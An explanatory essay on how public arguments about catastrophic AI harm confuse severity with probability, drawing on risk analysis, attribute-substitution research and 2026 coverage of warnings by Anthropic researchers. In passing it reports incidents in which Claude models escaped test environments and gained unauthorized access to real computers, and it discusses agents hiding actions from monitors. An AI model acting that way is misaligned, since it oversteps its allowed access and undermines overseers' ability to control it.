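# Severity and probability in public arguments about catastrophic AI harm, and the effect of vivid incidents

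## What a claim about catastrophic risk has to state

Public debate about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe depends on two different quantities. Severity is how much harm an outcome would do if it happened. Probability is the chance that it happens within a stated period, under stated assumptions about the AI systems involved, their access to the outside world and the safeguards around them. An extremely severe outcome can still be very unlikely, so knowing its severity is not enough to estimate its probability.

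People who are asked how likely an AI catastrophe is sometimes describe how bad it would be instead, as some public statements did in September 2026. Psychologists call the general mechanism attribute substitution, in which people answer a hard question with the answer to an easier one without noticing. Striking incidents can lead to a different error through the availability heuristic, by which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. One widely reported event can then make events of its type seem more common than the record shows. Someone who makes either mistake may be right about the severity or the incident but wrong to infer a probability from it.

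### The risk triplet and expected loss

Risk analysts already have a way to keep severity and probability separate. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each scenario s, with its probability p and damage x, forms a triplet (s, p, x). The risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

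A footnote in the same paper defines a hazard as a set of scenarios and their damage, without probabilities: H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. Its example is the ocean. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one, though the hazard is the same. By this definition, a detailed story of how an AI system might bring down civilization, with a death toll but no likelihood, describes a hazard. The story may be accurate and useful, but it is not yet a statement of risk. Article 3 of the EU AI Act likewise defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

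A common shortcut is to multiply the two. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, gives the formula E(d) = p × d, the probability of an event (usually per year) times its damage. The product is the expected loss. It puts unlike dangers on one scale, which is useful, but it hides a great deal. Take two invented risks, and suppose that each has the same chance every year, independently of the years before:

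| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a given year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in 50 years | about 99.5% | about 0.005% |

A and B have the same expected loss, although their severities and probabilities each differ by a factor of 100,000. After fifty years, an observer could estimate the chance of A fairly well by counting events, since about five should have occurred. B would almost certainly not have occurred, and that would also be true if its actual chance were 1 in 100,000, which would make the expected loss 100 deaths a year. The expected loss from a rare and enormous harm therefore depends heavily on a probability that observers can barely check from experience.

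Kaplan and Garrick found it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this equates an unlikely disaster with a likely but minor accident. They preferred to define it as probability *and* consequence, and recommended a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of reaching or exceeding it. They allowed that the curve can be reduced to a single number, but said this loses much of its information.

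### Turning "AI could kill everyone" into a claim

The sentence "AI could kill everyone" specifies only one part of the triplet, the consequence. It describes no scenario, and its only indication of probability is the word "could", which is true of anything with a chance above zero. Before a listener can assess the claim, the speaker has to say which event, by when, under what conditions, and in whose judgment.

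A claim about catastrophic risk has to state which event it means because "catastrophic" has no settled meaning. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, sets a low threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, summarize its definition as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic once it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. They count people affected, not people killed. Extinction is more severe than any of these. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*,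 point out that even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some humans survived.

Human extinction would involve about 160 million times as many deaths as an event that kills 50 people. Because extinction would also pass the 50-death threshold, the probability of the Californian event is an upper limit on the probability of extinction, which could be anywhere below it. "Existential catastrophe", another frequent phrase, is broader than "everyone dies". Sienicki and Sienicki include three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people could live through in good health and material comfort.

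A claim about probability also has to state a time period. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell notes that in its simplest form a risk can be just the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. An event with a steady 1% chance each year has a chance of about 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century, so three people could quote these figures and seem to disagree while holding the same view.

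The claim also has to state its conditions, namely which systems it covers, what access they have, and what safeguards are in place. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if companies hand unsupervised control of vital infrastructure to AI systems far more capable than today's, and a 10% chance that companies do so. The probability of catastrophe by that route is then 2%. Anyone who repeats the 20% without the condition makes the forecaster's estimate for that route ten times too high. Dropping the condition can also lead people to understate the risk, because a low estimate for present systems under close supervision is weak evidence about later systems without it.

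Finally, a claim has to state whose probability it gives. Kaplan and Garrick illustrated this with a case from Los Angeles, where some people had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was dangerous. Neither would have been reasoning badly, because risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense depends on what the observer knows. A probability is therefore hard to use if readers don't know whose it is and something about the evidence behind it.

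A complete claim might read (the content is invented): "If companies keep selling AI agents with open internet access and roughly today's safeguards, I estimate a 1% chance that, before the end of 2036, an attack which such agents carry out without human instruction will kill more than a million people within a year." Another person can dispute each part of this claim, and by 2037 people will be able to tell whether the condition held and whether the event occurred. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, want formal models of AI risk to give a similar estimate, the probability that a system passes a specified threshold of harm within a defined time.

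### Frequency and degree of belief

The 1% in that sentence is what Kaplan and Garrick called a probability, while the 1 in 10 yearly chance of an event that happens about once a decade is what they called a frequency. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A probability is a degree of belief, which measures how confident someone is on the evidence available. They used frequency to give probability a common scale. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blindfolded draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will produce 632 or lower. The same figure can then express confidence that a horse will win a race, or that an event that can happen only once will occur.

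If testers run an AI agent 200 times and it breaks a rule in 12 of the runs, the frequency of rule-breaking is 6% for that agent in that test. Human extinction has no such frequency because it can happen only once. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) used a mission to Mars as his example of a "one shot" situation, where only confidence can be quantified. For events that could in principle repeat but have not yet done so, he recommended combining frequency and confidence by stating the possible frequencies and how much belief each deserves. When evidence is thin, this produces a very wide curve over the possible frequencies. For most large AI harms, giving a wide curve is probably more honest than giving a single number.

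Kaplan and Garrick answered the frequent objection that nobody can speak of probability without data by arguing that when data are scarce, degrees of belief are all there is. Their argument justifies giving a number but doesn't make the number reliable. They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probability, but experts on AI are far from agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research on general-purpose AI, records that some specialists find a loss of human control over AI implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, behavior and deployment. People also trade personal estimates under the name p(doom), usually without specifying an event, date or condition, which makes it even harder to see what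 they disagree about.

Degrees of belief also have to cover scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of an American study of reactor safety objected that any list of accidents is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability it should have. The evidence always includes the years of experience in which nothing of the kind has happened. There are very few such years for AI agents with wide access to real systems, so this evidence is weak.

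### From capability to catastrophe

Most of what researchers can measure about AI today concerns the early steps in a long chain from capability to catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into a replica of a power company's network in a test, that is a demonstrated capability, because somebody has observed the system do it under conditions they can state. The next step is propensity, which here means how often the agent would break in when its task did not call for it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it *tends* to do. The agent also needs an opportunity, which requires a connection to a real network and permission, or a way around permission, to act there. Safeguards such as monitoring, access controls and engineers who can cut the connection then have to fail before the agent can cause harm, in this case a blackout in which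 people die. For a catastrophe, the blackout has to spread and last until it passes whatever threshold the speaker has chosen. Extinction would need a further argument because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, human populations are widely dispersed and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure.

The order can vary. When a criminal uses the agent, the criminal supplies the intention, and the agent may work exactly as its makers designed it. Sienicki and Sienicki also allow for routes with no sudden disaster, in which people gradually hand over authority that they cannot take back. For routes that do involve a sudden disaster, they insist that every step needs its own evidence or theoretical argument.

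The probability of catastrophe along one route is the probability of the first link, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Suppose a test has shown beyond doubt that a system has the capability, and five links remain (propensity, opportunity, failed safeguards, harm and catastrophe). The probability of catastrophe is about 59% if each link has a 9 in 10 chance given the ones before it, but 1 in 100,000 if each has a 1 in 10 chance. The test result is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output.

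Evidence about an early step toward catastrophe should still affect the estimated risk, by an amount that depends on how likely that step already seemed. Suppose a route to catastrophe requires a certain capability. Someone who learns only that the capability exists should take their earlier probability of catastrophe through that route and divide it by their earlier probability of the capability. This doubles the estimate for a person who had thought the capability 50% likely and raises it by a quarter for a person who had thought it 80% likely. If everyone already expected the capability, a demonstration of it should change their estimates very little, even if it is alarming to watch.

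The links are not independent. An agent that is good at hiding its actions from a monitor is also more likely to get past the safeguards, so multiplying separately estimated chances can give a result that is far too low. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), evaluations also often conflate propensity with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. An agent that never breaks in may be unwilling or unable to do so. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) notes that the worst behavior found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst a system could do.

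An incident outside the laboratory can be evidence about several links at once, because a system has actually done the thing in a real setting, despite safeguards that people relied on. That makes it stronger evidence than a test score. How much stronger depends partly on how many times the same thing could have happened but did not.

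## How public arguments about AI answer "how likely" with "how bad"

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires evidence about each step leading to it, and there is very little evidence about the later steps. But anyone can immediately say how terrible the catastrophe would be. When people face a hard question, they often answer a related, easier one instead. Kahneman and Frederick (2012) call this attribute substitution. In *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first published in 2002, they proposed it as the process behind many errors of intuitive judgment.

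### How attribute substitution works

Kahneman (2018) restates the definition in the text of his Nobel lecture. The target attribute is the quantity a person means to judge. If that quantity is hard to assess, a related one that comes to mind more readily, the heuristic attribute, can take its place. For example, most people don't know what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year, but they can tell immediately whether they remember any quick breakups. When asked for the proportion, they may answer that easier question instead.

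Suppose an interviewer asks a woman how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2036. No probability comes to mind, but the outcome does, along with a strong feeling about it. Without noticing, she translates the strength of that feeling into the scale the interviewer gave her, so "horrifying" becomes "quite likely" or "30%". Kahneman calls substitution a "silent process". The easier answer is relevant, takes no effort and comes with confidence, so people have little reason to check it. He counts emotional reactions among the most general substitutes, and cites work in which the intensity of people's fear determines how probable they rate a disaster.

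The classic test used a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, mechanical in his writing and not much interested in other people. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked one group to rank nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another to estimate how many students each field had. A third group, made up of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The sketch fitted the smaller fields best, and the psychology students knew it was based on personality tests of doubtful validity, so they should have relied mainly on the size of each field. Instead, their ranking matched the resemblance ranking almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

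The substitute can also come from a previous question. A survey that Kahneman cites asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question did. An interview that asks how AI might end the world before asking how likely this is could have a similar effect, although the survey did not test this.

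Expertise gives limited protection against this kind of mistake. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 people at meetings of psychologists, including several who had written statistics textbooks. Their quick guesses about statistical estimates were far from correct, though most of them could have worked out the right answers with a rough calculation. AI researchers who warn of extinction and the computer scientists who dismiss their warnings could make the same kind of mistake.

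### What Coxon and Hubinger said

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He said that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private, and that "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

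Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also commented, but he referred to a broader event and a shorter period.

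| | Coxon | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills everyone | AI kills all humans | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" |
| Period | By the end of the decade | Within the next decade | "In the next few years" |
| Probability | None given ("could") | More than 10% | None given ("could") |
| Conditions | None given | None given | None given |
| Whose belief | "The people building AI" | His own, for the figure | "AI developers" |

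Coxon's best-known sentence reports what other people believe, so it could be true even if they are mistaken. Two colleagues, Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, which makes it more credible as a report of opinion inside the company. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong about a probability.

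Coxon's wider argument hardly depends on a probability estimate. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argues that safety work at the companies is real but inadequate to the pressure of the race, and that private firms should not be making this decision alone. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the pressure would lead to.

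Hubinger's sentence comes much closer to a complete claim, since it gives an event, a period and a probability, and we know whose estimate it is. But the figure is only a lower limit, so it would fit a belief of 11% or of 80%. He stated no condition, so the natural reading is that he had already allowed for whatever companies and governments might do in those ten years. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's, and that he later described the risk from today's models as low. That is consistent with his estimate, which covers a decade in which he expects much more capable systems.

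The periods also differ. Coxon's is about four years and Hubinger's is ten, so "Jacob is correct" followed by "10%" doesn't mean a 10% chance by 2030. Combining the number from one post with the deadline from the other produces an estimate that neither man gave.

### What headlines and politicians did with the statements

The most common mistake journalists made was losing track of who held the belief that AI could kill everyone. Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributes to Coxon a claim that he had attributed to others, and her article later gives Hubinger's view as AI "could very well" kill everyone. Mint opened with a shortened quotation, "…it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and gave the full sentence further down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Coxon's concern that the two companies were acting irresponsibly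 in their pursuit of "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity". That wording leaves it unclear whether the existential risk is part of his view or the newspaper's own assumption.

Hubinger's figure changed too. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) dropped "more than", which makes the estimate sound lower and more exact than it was. The article's summary also made the estimate conditional by adding "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's post. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "soon" and left the number out of the headline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the number but attached it to "could", which read literally gives a more than 10% chance that extinction is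 possible. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* added that this was "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". The joke also treats a lower limit as an exact figure, but it compares one probability with another, which few of the serious articles did.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Cruz's phrase describes how the outcome feels, and someone could use it whether they thought the chance was 50% or 1 in 1,000. Some of the proposed policies might be sensible at a probability far below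 Hubinger's 10%, but in Lichtenberg's account no politician disputes that figure or says what probability their proposal assumes.

Axios called the warnings "self-evidently scary stuff" and, in the same sentence, "impossible to validate or appraise". The severity alone can scare a reader, but appraising the warnings requires some way to judge the probability. Axios also stressed that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. By then Coxon's post was on its way to more than 100 million views, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. Lichtenberg notes that the larger audience is not evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible.

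### Other ways of skipping the probability

Writers on AI tend to drop the uncertainty in stages. Few go straight from "could" to "will", and none of the headlines above did. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* kept "could" in the headline but opened by observing that everyone was suddenly talking about "AI killing us". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, turned an expressed fear into a threat, although he thinks the fear is exaggerated. A reader completed the change in a comment under his essay, writing that humanity was already over the edge and on the way down, and that extinction might come in the next five minutes. One comment can't show how common this is, but it shows how much a claim can change from the original post.

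Another form of argument presents "not zero" as an estimate. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, discussed the chance of human extinction with *Fortune*. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, introduced her answer as revealing "just how likely" she thought it was. Ibrahim answered "It's not zero" and added that "Anything beyond that is just me guessing". Her answer is consistent with both 1 in a billion and 99%. She was open about this, and she was just as skeptical of confident predictions of an AI paradise. The headline follows "warns" with "not zero", which makes her refusal to estimate sound like an alarming estimate.

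The same article shows how a probability given for one outcome can be attached to a worse one. Royle applies Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% to human extinction within three decades, while Lichtenberg, in the same magazine, applies it to "AI-driven catastrophe". Royle also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of the future going "really, really badly". Royle explains "the future" as "our existence", but people could survive a future that had gone very badly.

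Speakers also compare AI with a familiar disaster instead of giving a probability. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organization, published in 2023. Its signatories, who included Ibrahim, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement ranks the problem by importance but gives no probability or time period. People with very different estimates could therefore sign it, which was probably part of its appeal. A reader would be mistaken to conclude from it that extinction from AI must be about as likely as a pandemic. Pandemics have happened many times and have a base rate, while AI has never caused an extinction. Coxon's remark that no other human activity is as dangerous also leaves the probability unclear, because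 "level of danger" could refer to severity, probability or a mixture of both.

Others demand proof of safety. Coxon, according to the account of his thread in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, calls Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble" and argues that anyone who wants to compress the timeline for alignment should need far greater certainty that no safer path exists. This is a reasonable rule about who carries the burden of proof, and regulators ask something similar of drug companies. But it can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is. Nobody can prove that AI will never cause extinction, whether the chance is 1 in 5 or 1 in 10 million, so a company's failure to prove it is no evidence that the chance is high.

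### Treating "unlikely" or "unknown" as "never"

People can just as easily replace the question with one that makes the danger look smaller. Instead of asking how likely a catastrophe is over ten years, they ask whether today's systems could cause one, whether anything like it has happened yet, or what the people giving the warning stand to gain. These questions are easier to answer, and the reassuring answers may be correct.

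Newport's essay makes a serious argument about present systems. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. He thinks the alarm is really about one narrow class of agents, which companies have given hacking tools, few restrictions and days to run unsupervised. He does not believe agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten human existence, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. He still expects them to do a great deal of harm, and wants companies to stop building the dangerous kind.

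Newport makes a reasoned judgment about a specific type of system, but it doesn't fully answer Hubinger's claim, which covers whatever companies build before late 2036. Hubinger had already called the risk from existing models low. Newport's claim includes the qualifiers "built on language models" and "on their own", so it doesn't show that AI will *never* threaten humanity. He also gives no number, so his disbelief could mean a probability of 2% or 1 in a million, which call for different amounts of caution.

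An absence of past cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Newport mentions that OpenAI scanned "tens of millions" of records of coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. Even if there were 30 million independent records and the scan would have caught every such incident, a standard statistical rule would put the rate, with 95% confidence, only below about 1 in 10 million. That would still allow up to 100 incidents across a billion further tasks. The finding is reassuring about ordinary coding agents, but Newport would agree that it has little bearing on agents with more access and fewer restrictions.

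Readers can also conclude that something does not happen because a particular study did not show it. Financial Express explained that Anthropic's controlled experiments did not show that today's AI systems can escape into the real world, which was a fair reading of the experiments. But Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents in July, which Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* recounts. In these incidents, Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computers. A reader who concluded from the Financial Express article that this does not happen would have been wrong when it was published.

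Other critics question the companies' motives. Axios reports that they accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. If they are right, the companies' testimony deserves less weight. But a listener who gives it no weight should return to the probability they held before hearing it, which was presumably not zero. The charge also fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his shares. Forlini has a better complaint, that Coxon offered no documents, examples or timelines for anyone to check. That is a good reason not to raise an estimate much because of his post, but it isn't a reason to lower it.

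The word "low" is also ambiguous. A 1% chance of rain is low, but most people wouldn't board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. When someone calls the probability of extinction low, the listener can't tell whether they mean small enough to ignore or just below a half. Treating an unknown probability as zero is worse, because it means claiming to be certain that the event won't happen. Ibrahim avoided this mistake when she declined to guess at a figure but said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

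### Telling a substitution from an answer

None of this proves that any particular speaker substituted one attribute for another. Kahneman considered a rival explanation of his results, that people had understood the question differently, and accepted that it is sometimes right. For example, someone asked who is likely to win a basketball game may reasonably think they're being asked which team is stronger. But he thought this unlikely as a general explanation, since educated people don't believe that probability means resemblance.

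The rival explanation is more plausible in arguments about AI. "How big is the risk?" can mean the probability alone or probability and severity together, and a person who replies by describing extinction may have understood it in the second sense. Many public statements don't answer a question. Coxon was explaining why he had quit, so he was not necessarily substituting something else for the probability he left out. A politician who knows that the question was "how likely" and talks about the horror of extinction anyway is dodging it. This isn't attribute substitution, which requires that the speaker not notice the switch.

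Hubinger gave a number, so he did not answer "how likely" with "how bad". People who disagree with him should ask how he arrived at it, because fear could still have influenced the number. In another study that Kahneman describes, participants estimated the home team's probability of winning in 20 basketball games, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength. They had apparently based the probabilities on their judgments of strength. Hubinger's post does not show whether he similarly based his number on something else, such as fear.

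A speaker who argues openly from expected loss is not answering "how likely" with "how bad". Such a speaker might say, "I can't tell you the probability, but extinction would be so terrible that even a small chance justifies strict controls." The speaker gives severity as a reason for acting and admits that the probability is unknown. Listeners may reject the argument, but they can see what it is based on.

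According to Kahneman, people who notice that they have answered the wrong question either adjust their answer or give it up. The simplest check is therefore to ask the speaker, "What chance would you give it, by when, and why?" The speaker can then state a probability or, as Ibrahim did, say that they never had one in mind. If they only describe the catastrophe again, they still haven't answered the question.

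Readers can check whether an argument supports the probability of a harm or only its severity by substituting a milder outcome and seeing which reasons still apply. Suppose the writer says that AI agents will probably kill everyone, and the reader replaces this with agents deleting everyone's holiday photographs. "Agents have already got past the controls on them" is still a reason to expect trouble. "There would be no second chance" no longer applies, because it was only about severity. For arguments that dismiss the risk, readers can change the date instead. "Today's agents are too limited" may be true in 2026 but be a poor guide to 2036. Another argument is that human populations are hard to wipe out because they are widely dispersed, and that will probably be as good a reason in 2036 as it is now.

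## What experiments show about severity and judged probability

A terrible outcome can distort people's response to a risk in two ways. In probability neglect, people react almost as strongly to a small chance of the outcome as to a large one. For example, someone may correctly believe that a plane has a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing and still refuse to board. People may also judge an event more probable because it would be worse.

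Psychologists test for probability neglect by varying the probability of the same outcome and measuring how strongly people react. To test whether severity raises probability estimates, they vary the outcome, keep its probability the same and ask people to estimate that probability. Public arguments about AI rarely allow either test. If a listener hears Hubinger's "more than 10%" and demands a ban on AI development, nobody can tell whether the listener would have demanded it just as firmly at 0.1%, or has privately raised the estimate to 40% because so much is at stake.

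### Paying to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment and say how much they would pay to stay out of it. Some imagined a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and others a chance of a $20 penalty. The researchers gave some participants a probability of 1% and others 99%. The median payments were:

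| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payment to avoid the penalty was 18 times as high at a 99% chance as at a 1% chance, while the payment to avoid the shock was less than one and a half times as high. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, used this result to argue that strong emotions lead people to focus on the bad outcome and think too little about its likelihood. He claimed that probability still affects people when a danger frightens them, but far less than standard theory predicts.

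In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) had already proposed a reason. Most theories of choice assume that people combine how bad each outcome would be with how likely it is, but they argued that feelings also have a separate influence. In experiments that they reviewed, and that Sunstein describes, participants waited through a countdown for a painful shock. A stronger shock produced a stronger bodily reaction, but a more probable one did not. In another study, the highest prices people said they would pay for risky investments varied with the probabilities, but their reported worry hardly did.

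The investment study shows that people can be roughly as worried by a small chance as by a large one and still account for the difference when they spend money. A survey of how worried people are about AI may therefore reveal little about how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Sunstein ran his own experiment with a more realistic danger, arsenic in drinking water. He randomly assigned 83 law students at the University of Chicago to four groups and asked for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk. Two groups considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and two a risk of 1 in 100,000. At each level, one group also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The table gives mean payments, with medians in brackets:

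| | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

As Sunstein had predicted, the tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by a larger percentage with the plain description (173%) than with the gruesome one (81%). But the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. The increases were also close in dollars, at about $123 and $108, so the evidence for neglect depends on comparing percentages. The medians fit his prediction better, because the median for the gruesome description did not change. Sunstein warned against relying on the medians, since the students could choose from only seven amounts. The highest was "$800 or more", which is less than ten times the mean of $132.95 for the gruesome description at the lower risk, so the scale could not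 have recorded a tenfold increase in that condition.

The experiment gives firmer evidence that, across both descriptions, students would pay only about twice as much to remove ten times the risk. Many of them apparently saw both risks as small and didn't distinguish much between them.

In the first study of *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), 40 students at the University of Basel said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect. They then chose between drugs that carried different chances of side effects, and between lotteries that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount the student had named for it. Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and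 2.5 francs for B, so a student who weighs both outcome and probability should choose B. A student who considers only the worst possible outcome chooses A, because fever is less bad.

When the options differed in expected value, students chose the better one 61% of the time with money but only 49% with side effects. Statistical models suggested that people more often compared the outcomes and disregarded the probabilities when choosing between side effects. In a later study, the researchers tracked which information participants looked at and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were upsetting. This is more direct evidence of neglect than the shock experiment, which recorded only the amounts people would pay.

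### Fear, or the lack of a price

Most people can work out 1% of a $20 penalty, but not 1% of an electric shock. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, attribute the results to this difference. They argue that people can combine a sum of money with a probability fairly easily but have trouble doing so with most other outcomes. Between impossibility and certainty, people are therefore less sensitive to the probability of getting or losing a thing than to the probability of getting or losing money. If this is right, the same insensitivity should appear with objects that cause no fear, such as a coffee mug.

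The experiments by Pachur and colleagues can't settle the question, because they too compared money with something else. Sunstein's experiment comes closer, since all his students considered the same kind of outcome and only the description changed. But the difference was not significant, so the experiment gives his theory little support. He also reports a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. This suggests that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart even without a frightening description.

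Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that people preferred a less emotional prize if they were certain to get it, but a more emotional one if the chance of winning was low. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce this in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated earlier experiments across many samples and settings. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, they found a very small difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.08). Their test concerned attractive prizes, so it doesn't refute the result for shocks, but it does make the theory behind both results less secure.

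Human extinction is frightening and has no obvious price, so either explanation predicts that people will respond weakly to estimates of its probability. If fear is responsible, a calmer description should help, but if people lack a way to combine the outcome with the number, they need comparisons with risks they already understand.

Peter Sandman and colleagues, whose work Sunstein describes, studied reactions to nuclear waste, which outrages people, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly does not. At the same level of risk, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat. The effect of outrage was about as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After the researchers added comparisons with normal risk levels, the effect shrank but was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference.

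Neglecting probability can also make people too calm. Sunstein cites insurance experiments in which people treated risks below some threshold as zero, and paid far more than the expected loss for protection against risks above it. In another study, researchers told people that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seatbelt. Over 40,000 trips, about two a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to about 1%. People could make the same mistake if they hear that an AI agent almost never misbehaves on a single task and don't ask how many tasks there will be.

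In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants the probability, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. A person who focuses on the worst case because no reliable number exists is not neglecting probability, and Sunstein allowed that this focus can be sensible when people cannot assign probabilities. The results therefore apply best to audiences who have heard a specific estimate and accept it. They suggest that Hubinger's post might have caused almost as much alarm if he had written "1%". This extrapolates from experiments on shocks and side effects, but a researcher could test it by randomly assigning readers to versions of the post with different numbers.

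### When a worse outcome gets a higher number

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, tested whether an event's severity raises people's estimates of its probability. They gave participants an objective representation of the probability, so participants did not have to guess it from memory or news reports. For controllable events, participants still judged an extremely bad event more likely than a more neutral one.

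Harris and colleagues favored an explanation based on the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating a risk over the idea that a bad outcome automatically makes people think it is likely. Suppose a homeowner has to estimate the chance that a river will flood. If her estimate is too high, she wastes money on sandbags, but if it is too low, she may lose the house. When she isn't sure, she has a reason to choose a figure toward the upper end of her range. If she can do nothing about the flood, she no longer has that reason, because a low estimate does no more harm than a high one.

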